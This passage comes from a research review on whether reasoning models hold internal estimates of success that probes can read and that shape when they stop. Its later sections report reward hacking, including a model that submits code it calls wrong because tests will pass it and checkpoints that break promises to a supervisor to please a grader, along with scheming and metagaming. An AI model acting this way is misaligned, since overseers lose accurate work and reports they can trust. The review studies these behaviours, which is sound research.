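Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the AUC within problems is 0.5 and the AUC between problems is 0.99. If a study collects one attempt per problem, λ is zero and the AUC can't show whether the probe has learned anything about individual attempts.

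To test how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts success, Bulut took about 192,000 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. Most problems had only one other attempt. This score ignores the solution itself, yet its AUC was 0.873, as high as those of many published probes.

Bulut then reconstructed a result David published in 2025, in which a probe predicted success from the first few tokens of a trace. On 128 MATH problems, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe had an AUC of 0.849 after four tokens. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts to compare, the AUC was 0.496. Four tokens contain almost no information about an attempt, but the hidden state still carries information about the question. By 16 tokens, even the overall AUC had fallen below 0.6.

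A probe trained to find differences between attempts at the same problem did little better on average. The exceptions were three problems where the model rarely failed. On two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered with little reasoning.

This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, whose probe read the hidden state after the model had produced an answer, when there was already something to judge. Bulut predicts that the same controls would lower their AUCs a good deal but did not test this. Zhang and colleagues' data would allow the test, since most traces contained several answers to the same problem.

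The nearest available test used factual questions. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, probed the hidden states of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, between the end of the chain of thought and the answer. On EntityQuestions, where Qwen answered only 27% of questions correctly, its probe had an AUC of 0.913 and a calibration error of 0.014, compared with 0.529 for the confidence the model stated in words. But among different answers to the same question, the AUCs were only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as a majority vote.

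So a well-calibrated probe may mainly detect which questions the model can answer. This effect could be stronger for factual questions, because a model that lacks a fact has little basis for ranking its guesses, whereas a mathematical attempt can contain a visible slip. Yuan and colleagues did find differences between solutions to the same mathematics problem. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems, and in four ordinary models the wrong solutions had error scores 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than the right ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to AUCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. For the distilled reasoning model, only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions, and the difference was in the opposite direction but not significant.

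Difficulty is still useful to know, since the model's pass rate on a problem is a trace's starting value. But rewards within a task also show which actions helped. A reading of difficulty can't replace them because it stays the same whether the attempt is going well or badly.

### Length and wording

A probe might also pick up how long the model has been writing. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers tended to follow longer traces than its right ones on all three datasets examined. The probe could also rely on familiar phrases, since a trace full of "Wait" and "Alternatively" probably isn't going well.

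In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models solving hard mathematics problems. Their probe was a small transformer that took the hidden states of all the steps so far as input. They compared it with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences, the position of the final answer and the frequency of sentences that verify or backtrack. They also removed the part of the probe's score that they could predict from trace length, difficulty, the source of the problem and the form of the answer.

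| Method | AUC, Qwen3-4B | AUC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Classifier on eleven text features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe after removing length, difficulty and format | 0.729 | 0.722 |

The probe beat simple text features by less than 0.05, the margin the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Still, an AUC of 0.72 after the controls is well above chance, and adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUC by 0.034 to 0.041. The hidden states evidently hold some information that length, difficulty and these features miss. A more capable reader might find this information in the text, since features such as sentence counts can't detect an algebra mistake.

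### The final result and the value of a trace

A probe trained on final results learns to predict whether a trace's final answer is right, but a model deciding whether to continue needs the trace's value, meaning the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point. Subhnil and colleagues measured this directly by cutting each wrong trace at many points, letting the model continue 8 or 16 times from each, and counting how often it reached the right answer. Some wrong traces passed a point after which the success rate never again rose above 10%. Others were near misses, where the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested.

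With Qwen3-8B, the probe scored the lost trace higher than the near miss at the end in 76% of pairs, the opposite of what would be expected if it tracked value. It gave 81% of lost traces at least an even chance of being right, compared with 47% of near misses. This may be because a lost trace often ends with the model settled on its wrong answer, which makes the trace resemble a successful one, while in a near miss the model has not yet settled.

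Another probe used the same hidden states but was trained on the measured success rates of wrong traces. It ranked the near miss higher in 60% of pairs. A probe can therefore recover either order from the hidden states, depending on how it is trained, although these two probes also differed in design. Predicting the exact chance of success at each step was harder. A third probe, trained to do this on traces that had once been recoverable, had a larger average error than a rule that always predicted zero.

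That rule is hard to beat if most of the true values are close to zero, and 8 or 16 continuations give only a rough estimate of each one. For about half of the traces, the hidden state saved for the final step came from an earlier step. A probe trained on more continuations and on hidden states from the correct steps might predict value more accurately.

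## Does the model act on an internal estimate of success?

A probe can recover information from a model's hidden states even if the model never uses it. For example, a probe could probably recover the language of a question, which has no bearing on whether 3 × 7 + 8 equals 29. Zhang and colleagues saved tokens by stopping traces early, which also hints that a model can leave useful information unused.

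To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the model behaves differently. They can remove it by setting part of the network's activity to zero (ablation), or strengthen or weaken it by adding a vector to the hidden state (steering).

Behaviour can also change for other reasons. Ablation may break something the model needs for every task, and steering may push the hidden state somewhere it would never go by itself. The evidence therefore has to be fairly specific. If a model acts on an estimate of success, lowering the estimate should make it check, retry or change its method, and raising the estimate should make it stop. Neither change should affect how well it does algebra. The estimate should also correlate with these choices when nobody intervenes.

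### The heads that look back at the target

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with the R1-Zero recipe. The trained model used almost the same format every time, writing one attempt per line and ending each line with "(this works)" or a rejection such as "(not 28)" when the target was 28. The researchers could therefore look at the same point in each attempt, just after the result and before the verdict.

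They trained linear probes on about 328,000 hidden states from this moment. In most layers, the probes could tell right attempts from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy. Each probe also supplied a direction for success and one for failure, which the researchers used to find the weights responsible. In each layer of the network, a component called a gated linear unit adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state:

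output = Σ mⱼvⱼ

Training fixes the vectors vⱼ, and the current input determines their weights mⱼ. Lee and colleagues picked the 50 vectors in each layer closest to the success direction and the 50 closest to the failure direction. Many of them made recognisable words more likely. For the success vectors, these were words such as "yes" and "correct". For the failure vectors, they were often Chinese words for "failed" or "not enough".

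Switching off the success vectors weakened the verdict but didn't reverse it. Before the intervention, the model gave "this" a probability of 0.98 after a correct attempt. The probability after the intervention is 0.70 in the paper's text, but 0.54 in one caption and 0.51 in another. "This" is still the more likely word at all three values, by a fairly secure margin at 0.70 but only barely at 0.51.

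Switching off the failure vectors as well made the model miss more of its right answers, because an inactive vector in this network has a small negative weight rather than zero. A failure vector with a negative weight points towards success, so removing it reduces the support for "this".

Disabling attention heads had a much larger effect. A head lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In 33 of the model's 576 heads, at least 10% of the attention went to the target number when a correct result appeared. (An appendix gives the count as 25 heads.) Lee and colleagues zeroed the output of these heads on 300 puzzles that the model had previously solved. The model then rejected its correct answers almost every time and kept searching.

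Zeroing three heads, all in layer 17 of 36, also made the check fail. Lee and colleagues found them by ranking heads by how strongly their weights would activate the success vectors, then zeroing heads in that order until the check failed. With the three heads off, most of the success vectors' activations fell to around zero or below. Other ranking methods produced larger sets of heads that also disabled the check when zeroed, including one set of 8 heads and two sets of 17 heads. The three heads are therefore a critical part of the check but not the whole mechanism, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

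In the retry model, this intervention cuts t, the rate at which the check accepts right answers, almost to zero, so nothing triggers the end of the trace.

Steering can also produce the opposite error, in which the model accepts a wrong answer. With the numbers 3, 87 and 38 and the target 46, the steered model reached 52, wrote "Yes, we got it!" and submitted the expression as its answer. In another example, it put an exclamation mark after 52 although the target was 74, then wrote "No luck" and continued. Lee and colleagues treat steering as a side experiment and give three such examples but no success rate.

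The check predates reinforcement learning. Given five worked examples in its prompt, the base model wrote in the same format, and removing the heads that attend to the target nearly always made it reject right answers, at least at first. Removing only the three heads had less effect than it did in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

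The general reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was harder to disrupt. Even with 351 of its 1,920 attention heads turned off, it usually rejected a right answer at first but then corrected itself, writing, for example, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." A larger model apparently has more than one way to recognize a right answer.

These results are good evidence that a computation inside the network decides the verdict and that the verdict affects whether the trace continues. How it does so is less clear. The model might continue because of its internal state or because it has just written "not". Researchers could distinguish these explanations by inserting "this works" while the heads are turned off.

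The computation also compares a finished result with a number in the prompt. An estimate of value would have to differ between two promising lines of reasoning before either reached a total. Lee and colleagues distinguish this kind of check from one that relies on general knowledge, and only speculate that the two use similar parts of the network.

### Value neurons and TD-error neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value itself. They trained a small two-layer network to estimate it from the hidden state at each token, using temporal-difference (TD) learning. The TD error is the change in estimated value from one step to the next:

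δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) during the trace

δ = r − V(s_T) at the end

V(sₜ) is the probe's estimate after token t, s_T is the finished trace, r is the reward of 0 or 1, and γ is a discount so close to 1 that it hardly matters here. Training minimises the sum of squared errors. If the estimates in a short trace are 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, and the answer is right, the errors are 0, +0.4, −0.1 and +0.4. Training moves the last estimate towards the reward and each earlier one towards the estimate after it, so no one has to label the intermediate steps.

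Xu and colleagues then removed inputs from the probe, starting with those that had the smallest weights. Even with less than 1% of the inputs left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, although each is one number in the hidden state.

The main test probed the model before it had written anything. At that point, all attempts at a problem share the same hidden state, so the probe can only measure how likely the model is to solve the problem. Its AUC averaged 0.67 over four models and two datasets, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. For one of the models, question length predicted success better than the probe did on both datasets. At the end of the response, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8, but this figure doesn't separate what the probe had learned about the attempt from what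 it had learned about the problem.

The researchers trained a second probe to predict the TD error, measured as the change in value across a paragraph. They estimated the value at the end of each paragraph by sampling several continuations from that point. They kept only paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. On these, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 across layers. It dropped to 0.15 when they included changes as small as 0.1.

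Again, a small share of coordinates was enough. Xu and colleagues call these coordinates dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. In their examples, the value of coordinate 1,517 in layer 5 rises when the model finds a key step and falls when it makes a mistake.

When an outside program used the probe's signal to choose among four candidates for each next paragraph, accuracy on MATH-500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. In this setup the program, rather than the model, acts on the signal.

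Xu and colleagues tested whether the model needs the value neurons by zeroing the top 1% of them in one layer at a time. The model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained by reinforcement learning, which solved 75.2% of MATH-500 with nothing zeroed. The table gives its accuracy in per cent after zeroing the same number of coordinates chosen in different ways. "Next-token" coordinates come from a probe trained to predict the next word instead of the reward. Wanda is a method that identifies the important parts of a network partly by the size of activations.

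| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8%, but it had little effect on factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are specifically linked to reward.

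### What a loss of accuracy can show

These coordinates matter for reasoning, but the model may not use them as an estimate of value. A probe for success picks out coordinates that help predict whether the model will solve a problem. Some of these may hold information that the model needs to solve it, and zeroing them would then lower accuracy even if the model computed no estimate of its chances.

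The damage is also too large to be explained by the loss of self-assessment alone. In Kang and colleagues' test, removing all reflection after the first answer lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 by only 3 points, while zeroing value neurons in layer 5 lowered the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' model by 74 points. Some of that drop might still come from losing an estimate of value, since such an estimate could guide every line of a solution and not only the checks after the first answer. But a model that gets almost nothing right has probably lost the ability to do the mathematics.

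The intervention may have done little harm on factual questions because their answers are short. If it corrupts one token in 500, a 350-token solution has about a 50% chance of containing no corrupted tokens, while a five-token answer has a 99% chance. The comparison also used only layer 2, where zeroing value neurons did the least harm. A better comparison would be a task with long outputs that needs no reasoning, such as copying a text.

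Xu and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that the value neurons overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Suppose a coordinate always lies between 48 and 52, and only its small variations carry information about success. Setting it to zero removes that information but also moves the coordinate about 50 units from its normal value, which could disrupt later computation. Setting it to its average of 50 would remove the information while keeping the coordinate within its normal range.

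Some of their controls count against this explanation. In layer 2, zeroing coordinates known for massive activations left accuracy at 76.0%. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", which dominate measures of similarity between hidden states, lowered it to 65.8%, still far above 37.0%. The next-token probe also identified almost entirely different coordinates, though large activations might have been expected to influence that probe too. Xu and colleagues still regard the question as open, and they are also unsure whether probes trained on different traces would identify the same coordinates.

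The value neurons in the base model and in two models derived from it by reinforcement learning overlap far more than they would by chance. When each set contains 1% of coordinates, the base model shares roughly 44% of its set with each of the others, calculated from the published overlap. This suggests that whatever the probe finds was largely present before reinforcement learning. But coordinates with large activations could also persist through training, so the overlap doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

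Xu and colleagues mention a preregistered independent replication by Nell Watson and say that it improved their understanding of the results, but they don't report what she found. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) raises a related criticism, based on neurons that respond to numbers in 17 language models. Ranking neurons by linear correlation with the number turned up only those whose activity rose or fell steadily. A less restrictive criterion also turned up neurons that responded most to a middle value. The selection method could likewise determine which kind of neuron a search for value neurons finds.

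TD errors inside a language model would be less surprising on reinforcement learning problems given in its context, because these problems supply rewards for the model to compare with its expectations and a chain of thought doesn't. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 70B on such problems in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*.

### Shifting confidence

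A sharper test changes the model's confidence and looks at a decision that should depend on it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used the decision whether to answer a question. Four models first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, which gave the researchers a measure of confidence. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues modelled the choice as

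P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · difficulty)

where σ is the same function as in a linear probe and difficulty is measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs. Confidence predicted abstention even with difficulty in the formula, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternatives. The models therefore weren't just abstaining on questions that are hard for everyone.

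In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also computed the average difference in hidden states between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to the model's hidden states or subtracted it from them. Shifting the states toward high confidence made the model abstain less often, and shifting them toward low confidence had the opposite effect.

This evidence meets two of the requirements, because confidence predicts whether the model abstains without intervention, and shifting confidence changes whether it abstains. But Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence by the margin between the best answer and the option to abstain. Their vector may therefore contain some of the decision itself, so part of its effect on abstention may result from how they defined confidence. The model also answered immediately, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning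 traces.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem and studies chains of thought from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, but about 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer. After each proposal, a model can either stop or continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But".

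The researchers inserted a request after each proposed answer for the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed a confidence direction by taking the difference between the average hidden states for high and low ratings, without using information about whether the model had stopped or continued. They then removed the request and shifted the hidden state along this direction at the last token of a proposed answer.

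Raising confidence made a backtracking word 22 to 34 percentage points less likely as the next token, depending on the model, and lowering confidence made one 36 to 42 points more likely. Because the effect appeared at the next token, the model can't have been responding to more confident wording in its own text.

When the researchers kept steering from a proposal in the middle of a trace, the rest of the trace also changed. The figures are averages over the three models.

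| Confidence | Further answer proposals | Remaining length |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 4.2 fewer | 1,323 tokens shorter |
| Lowered | 4.8 more | 2,511 tokens longer |

Accuracy hardly changed at these settings, so the intervention doesn't seem to have damaged the models' mathematical ability, which is its main advantage over zeroing value neurons. Raising confidence from the beginning of the trace, before the model had an answer, somewhat reduced accuracy on hard problems. For Olmo 3 32B, accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because the model no longer backtracked when it needed to.

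Earlier work, such as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), steered backtracking with vectors made from examples of it. This shows that something in the hidden state can trigger backtracking, but not that confidence normally does. Cheng and colleagues compared their confidence direction with a vector built from the difference between stopping and continuing. That vector changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but it hardly changed the model's stated confidence. The two directions were also nearly perpendicular, so the confidence direction is more than another trigger for backtracking.

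Without steering, position along the confidence direction also predicted whether Olmo and Qwen3 would stop, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the distilled DeepSeek model, position did not correlate with stopping, but it did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word. Olmo and Qwen3 had been through reinforcement learning, which might have strengthened the link between confidence and stopping, but three models are too few to establish this.

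The model sometimes stops for reasons other than confidence. In some traces, it gave up after a long search and settled for its current answer. Cheng and colleagues also warn that steering a model along a direction doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction to the same extent.

The direction may represent how committed the model is to an answer rather than the chance that the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that the confidence a model reports mostly reflects this commitment. If so, Cheng and colleagues may have changed how committed the model was, and we would expect a more committed model to stop sooner.

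### An experiment that would decide

A model that uses an estimate of success to decide whether to stop reasoning has to compare c, the chance that its current answer is right, with V, the chance of success if it continues.

Researchers could therefore look for two directions in the hidden states just after an answer, one for c and one for V. They would measure V from repeated continuations, as Subhnil and colleagues did, and compare only attempts at the same problem. They would then shift one estimate at a time without changing the text.

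| Change | If the model acts on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Raise c | It stops sooner |
| Lower c | It checks the answer or tries again |
| Raise V | It continues even with a fairly good answer |
| Lower V for the current method only | It changes method |

Cheng and colleagues' results resemble the first two rows, though their direction may not represent c. Their counts of proposals don't cover the last row, because a model can propose the same answer many times without trying another method.

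The researchers would have to keep the shifts within the estimates' normal range and use random vectors of the same size as a control. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* points out that a vector of fixed length can be a large push in one model and a small one in another. The researchers would also have to check that the model's next calculations were as accurate as before.

The most informative version would restore an estimate instead of shifting it. Suppose researchers insert an error into a trace, the model's estimate drops, and the model writes "Wait". They could then rerun the trace with the error still in place but the estimate held at its earlier level. If the drop caused the model to reconsider, the model should now continue past the error. If it still writes "Wait", it must be detecting the error in some other way.

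## Does the estimate track correctness or the grader's approval?

If a model stops reasoning when some internal estimate of success is high, that estimate could be the chance that the answer is right or the chance that the grader will accept it. Outcome rewards depend directly only on whether the grader accepts the answer.

Value is the chance that an answer is rewarded, so even a perfect estimate of it would match the grader's judgment when the grader is wrong. Suppose the agent's function counts the days between two dates, and the grader's hidden test expects February 1900 to have 29 days when it actually had 28. A program with the correct leap-year rule would earn 0, while one with the wrong rule would earn 1. Training on this problem would reinforce a check that accepts 29 and discourage one that accepts only 28.

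### What training can and can't distinguish

If an answer key is right on all 1,000 training questions, a check for correctness and a check for approval give the same verdicts, so they lead to the same rewards and updates. If the key is wrong on 20 questions, training can favour one check over the other only on those 20. The model can learn to anticipate the grader's errors only if they follow a pattern. Random typing errors in the key add noise. If a test always ignores part of the answer, however, the model can easily learn that.

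*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) builds such a test. Each prompt gives six digits to convert and a rule that replaces each 1 with one pair of digits and each 2 with another. The right answer is a string of 12 ones and twos, but the grader checks only the last pair. The right answer passes, and so do 1,023 wrong ones. A model that checks all six pairs earns the same reward as one that checks only the last, and under a tight token limit the shorter check would have an advantage.

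Since the reward ignores the reasoning too, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models learn to guess and verify when they can't derive an answer. If so, training requires checking only whether an answer fits, not whether the reasoning supports it. The paper doesn't test this conjecture by training a model.

Probes have a similar problem, because they learn whatever their labels measure. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) computes a "correctness direction" from the differences between hidden states for programs that pass their tests and those that fail. If the tests were faulty, this direction would partly track passing the tests rather than being correct. Similarly, a probe's AUC of 0.9 against a mathematics answer key doesn't show whether the model represents which answers are true or which answers the key accepts.

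### Three hypotheses and a faulty test

A third possibility is that the estimate tracks familiarity, meaning how closely an answer resembles those the model has often read or written. Familiar answers tend to be both correct and accepted by the grader, so an estimate based on familiarity could predict success fairly well without representing correctness or the grader.

The three hypotheses make different predictions for February 1900. The table assumes that the model has learned the leap-year rule and has evidence that 29 is the test's expected answer.

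| The estimate follows | Wrong answer that passes (29) | Right answer that fails (28) | The model learns that the test now expects 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Low | High | No change |
| Expected approval | High | Low | Falls for 29, rises for 28 |
| Familiarity | High if such answers are common | High if such answers are common | No change |

Both assumptions are necessary. A model that believes 1900 was a leap year would rate the answer 29 highly even if its estimate tracks correctness. A model that knows the rule but has no hint of the fault would expect the right answer to pass, so its estimates of correctness and approval would agree.

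Familiarity is the hardest to isolate. The rule that every fourth year is a leap year probably appears in a lot of careless code, so familiarity could favour 29 just as expected approval does. The last column separates familiarity from expected approval by changing what the model believes about the grader while keeping the answer the same.

A model may also have more than one estimate. One could indicate that 28 is right and another that the test will reject it. It then matters which estimate determines when the model stops.

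### Why might a model have a reward of its own?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examine what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, which they call mesa-optimisation. Hubinger explains in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the objective a model learns to follow, the mesa-objective, can differ from the loss function used to train it. This leaves two problems: matching the loss function to what people want (outer alignment) and matching the mesa-objective to the loss function (inner alignment).

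A trace that tries several answers and keeps the one its check accepts is a small search with the check as its objective. The faulty leap-year test is therefore an outer failure, because it rewards the wrong thing. A model that still answered 28 would also have an inner mismatch, though in this case a desirable one.

In 2020, alignment researchers debated why training would build a second learning process inside a model when an outer one already updates its weights. One suggestion was that when the outer rewards are sparse, an inner learner might supply its own reward to get faster feedback. Another was that weight updates may be too slow or too rigid to adapt within a task. A third was that the outer loop can update the weights only after the model has acted and received its reward, so any learning that a task requires before then has to happen inside the model.

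The timing argument fits a chain of thought well, but some participants thought that "learning" was too grand a word. An agent playing Pong has to look at the ball and one playing a bandit has to look at its earlier payouts, but neither needs an inner reward to do so. The argument also does little to establish what an inner reward would measure. Comparing 31 with a target of 29 gives fast feedback and helps to earn the outer reward without involving any idea of a grader.

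Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward need not become a goal, since it only scales the updates to the weights. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) restate his point as the claim that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or representing it. This is a good reason not to assume that outcome reward produces an estimate of approval, but a model whose training data includes a lot about how people train and test language models could well form one.

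### Approval and scheming

Theories of scheming describe a model that behaves well in training to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Such a model would need an estimate of the grader's approval, because it would have to predict what the grader rewards and notice where this differs from what it would otherwise do. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model, presumably from late 2024, that already reasoned explicitly about reward when it entered alignment training. The post concludes that models at that level could find ways to game their training more easily than its author had expected.

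But an honest model needs the same estimate. To warn a user that a test wrongly expects 29, it has to determine that 28 is right and predict that the test will reject it. Making that prediction doesn't mean the model is trying to pass the test.

Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. A model may seek approval for its own sake (terminally) or to protect something else (instrumentally). Their definition covers both, because the two look the same while a grader is present.

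### Judging answers that trick a test

The most direct evidence on wrong answers that pass comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with GRPO, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward. They measured correctness with a complete set, which the model never trained on. By the end of training, about 65% of the model's programs passed the incomplete tests while almost entirely failing the complete ones.

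At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that included wrong ones of this kind. They asked whether each program solved the task and, in a separate prompt, whether a limited evaluator would accept it. They then classified what the model's reasoning said about the wrong programs that passed. At step 40, it presented 82% of them as correct and acknowledged 11% as wrong. By step 200, those figures were 14% and 74%.

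This is the opposite of what would have happened if the model's idea of correctness had turned into one of approval, because by step 200 it was earning rewards with programs like these. It also counts against familiarity as an explanation, at least for stated verdicts, since the model was now writing such programs far more often. In one trace from step 140, the model wrote that its program didn't solve the problem, but that the tests would accept it and it would submit it. If that trace is typical, the model kept a sense of what was correct but used expected approval to decide when it was done.

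A less interesting explanation for the early figures is that the model didn't yet understand why the programs were wrong, and learned this with practice. The first question also asks about the intended task, so the answers show that the model can judge correctness when asked, but not which estimate it uses unprompted.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for these judgements in the model's hidden states just before it answered. The directions they found predicted high scores for assessing correctness with an AUC of 0.86, and for predicting acceptance with an AUC of 0.90. The scores measure how clear and specific an assessment is, so "clearly right, because..." and "clearly wrong, because..." can both earn full marks. A high reading therefore doesn't mean that the model thinks the program is right, and we can't use the probes to fill in the table above.

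The researchers then removed three directions at once: one for assessing correctness, one for predicting acceptance and one for explaining the gap between them. The share of wrong programs that passed fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy in a setting without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. When they instead removed a direction for coding success, that accuracy fell to 44%. Removing the three directions also produced more ordinary failures, and because they were removed together, we can't tell how much of the effect came from predicting acceptance alone.

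In a further experiment, the model kept its estimate of approval but mostly stopped acting on it. At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training with the complete tests as the reward. Within 20 steps, the share of wrong programs that passed the incomplete tests fell from 40% to 6%. The model could still give a clear account of correctness, acceptance and the gap between them for about 73% of the wrong programs in the fixed collection, almost the same as before. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the incomplete tests, and the old behaviour returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

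*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also finds that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could identify such tricks as reward hacks, meaning ways to earn reward without doing the intended task, both before and after training on a faulty reward. Training did change its answers to questions that referred to the model itself, which the paper attributes to rationalisation rather than confusion. A model's stated assessment of its own work may therefore be a poorer guide to its estimate than its assessment of someone else's.

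A model can even work out the right answer in its trace and then submit a different one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes two traces from a small Qwen model that had collapsed under a majority-vote reward, much like the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained. In one, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derives the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed. Both times it then gives 0 as its final answer and receives full reward. The model doesn't assess the 0 in either excerpt. It may have expected approval, or training may have reinforced the habit of writing 0, as Turner's argument allows.

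### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran an experiment close to the one in the last column of the table. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

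Setting the two authorities against each other matters because, in earlier trials with only one authority, models often inferred that the other parties shared its preferences. A model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style might adopt that style to please the user.

The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

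| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership instead would have broken its promise more often in the right-hand column.

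The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. It may already have assumed that the grader does so. But the documents could also have had side effects. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises after seeing the documents, probably because all of them discussed honesty.

Choices of coding style, where neither option is more correct, showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while their response to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

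These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend more on expected approval, but not that its judgement of correctness changed. The late checkpoint's reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict before it sided with the grader, much like the trace from Beigi and colleagues. Deciding whether to keep a promise is also different from deciding whether an answer to a mathematics problem needs another check.

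There is less evidence from inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The steering result comes close to showing that the model uses such a representation, but a model can represent a grader without estimating the chance that it will accept a given answer.

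### Reasoning about the scorer

In some traces, the model reasons openly about the grader. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray metadata refers to a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and returns 4. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any such reasoning in the trace.

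Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, study a broader category called metagaming, which OpenAI's alignment blog defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story. Metagaming increased over a training run in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. It does not necessarily mean that the model is seeking approval. Summarizing the o3 work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues note that a model can reason about oversight and then ignore what the grader prefers.

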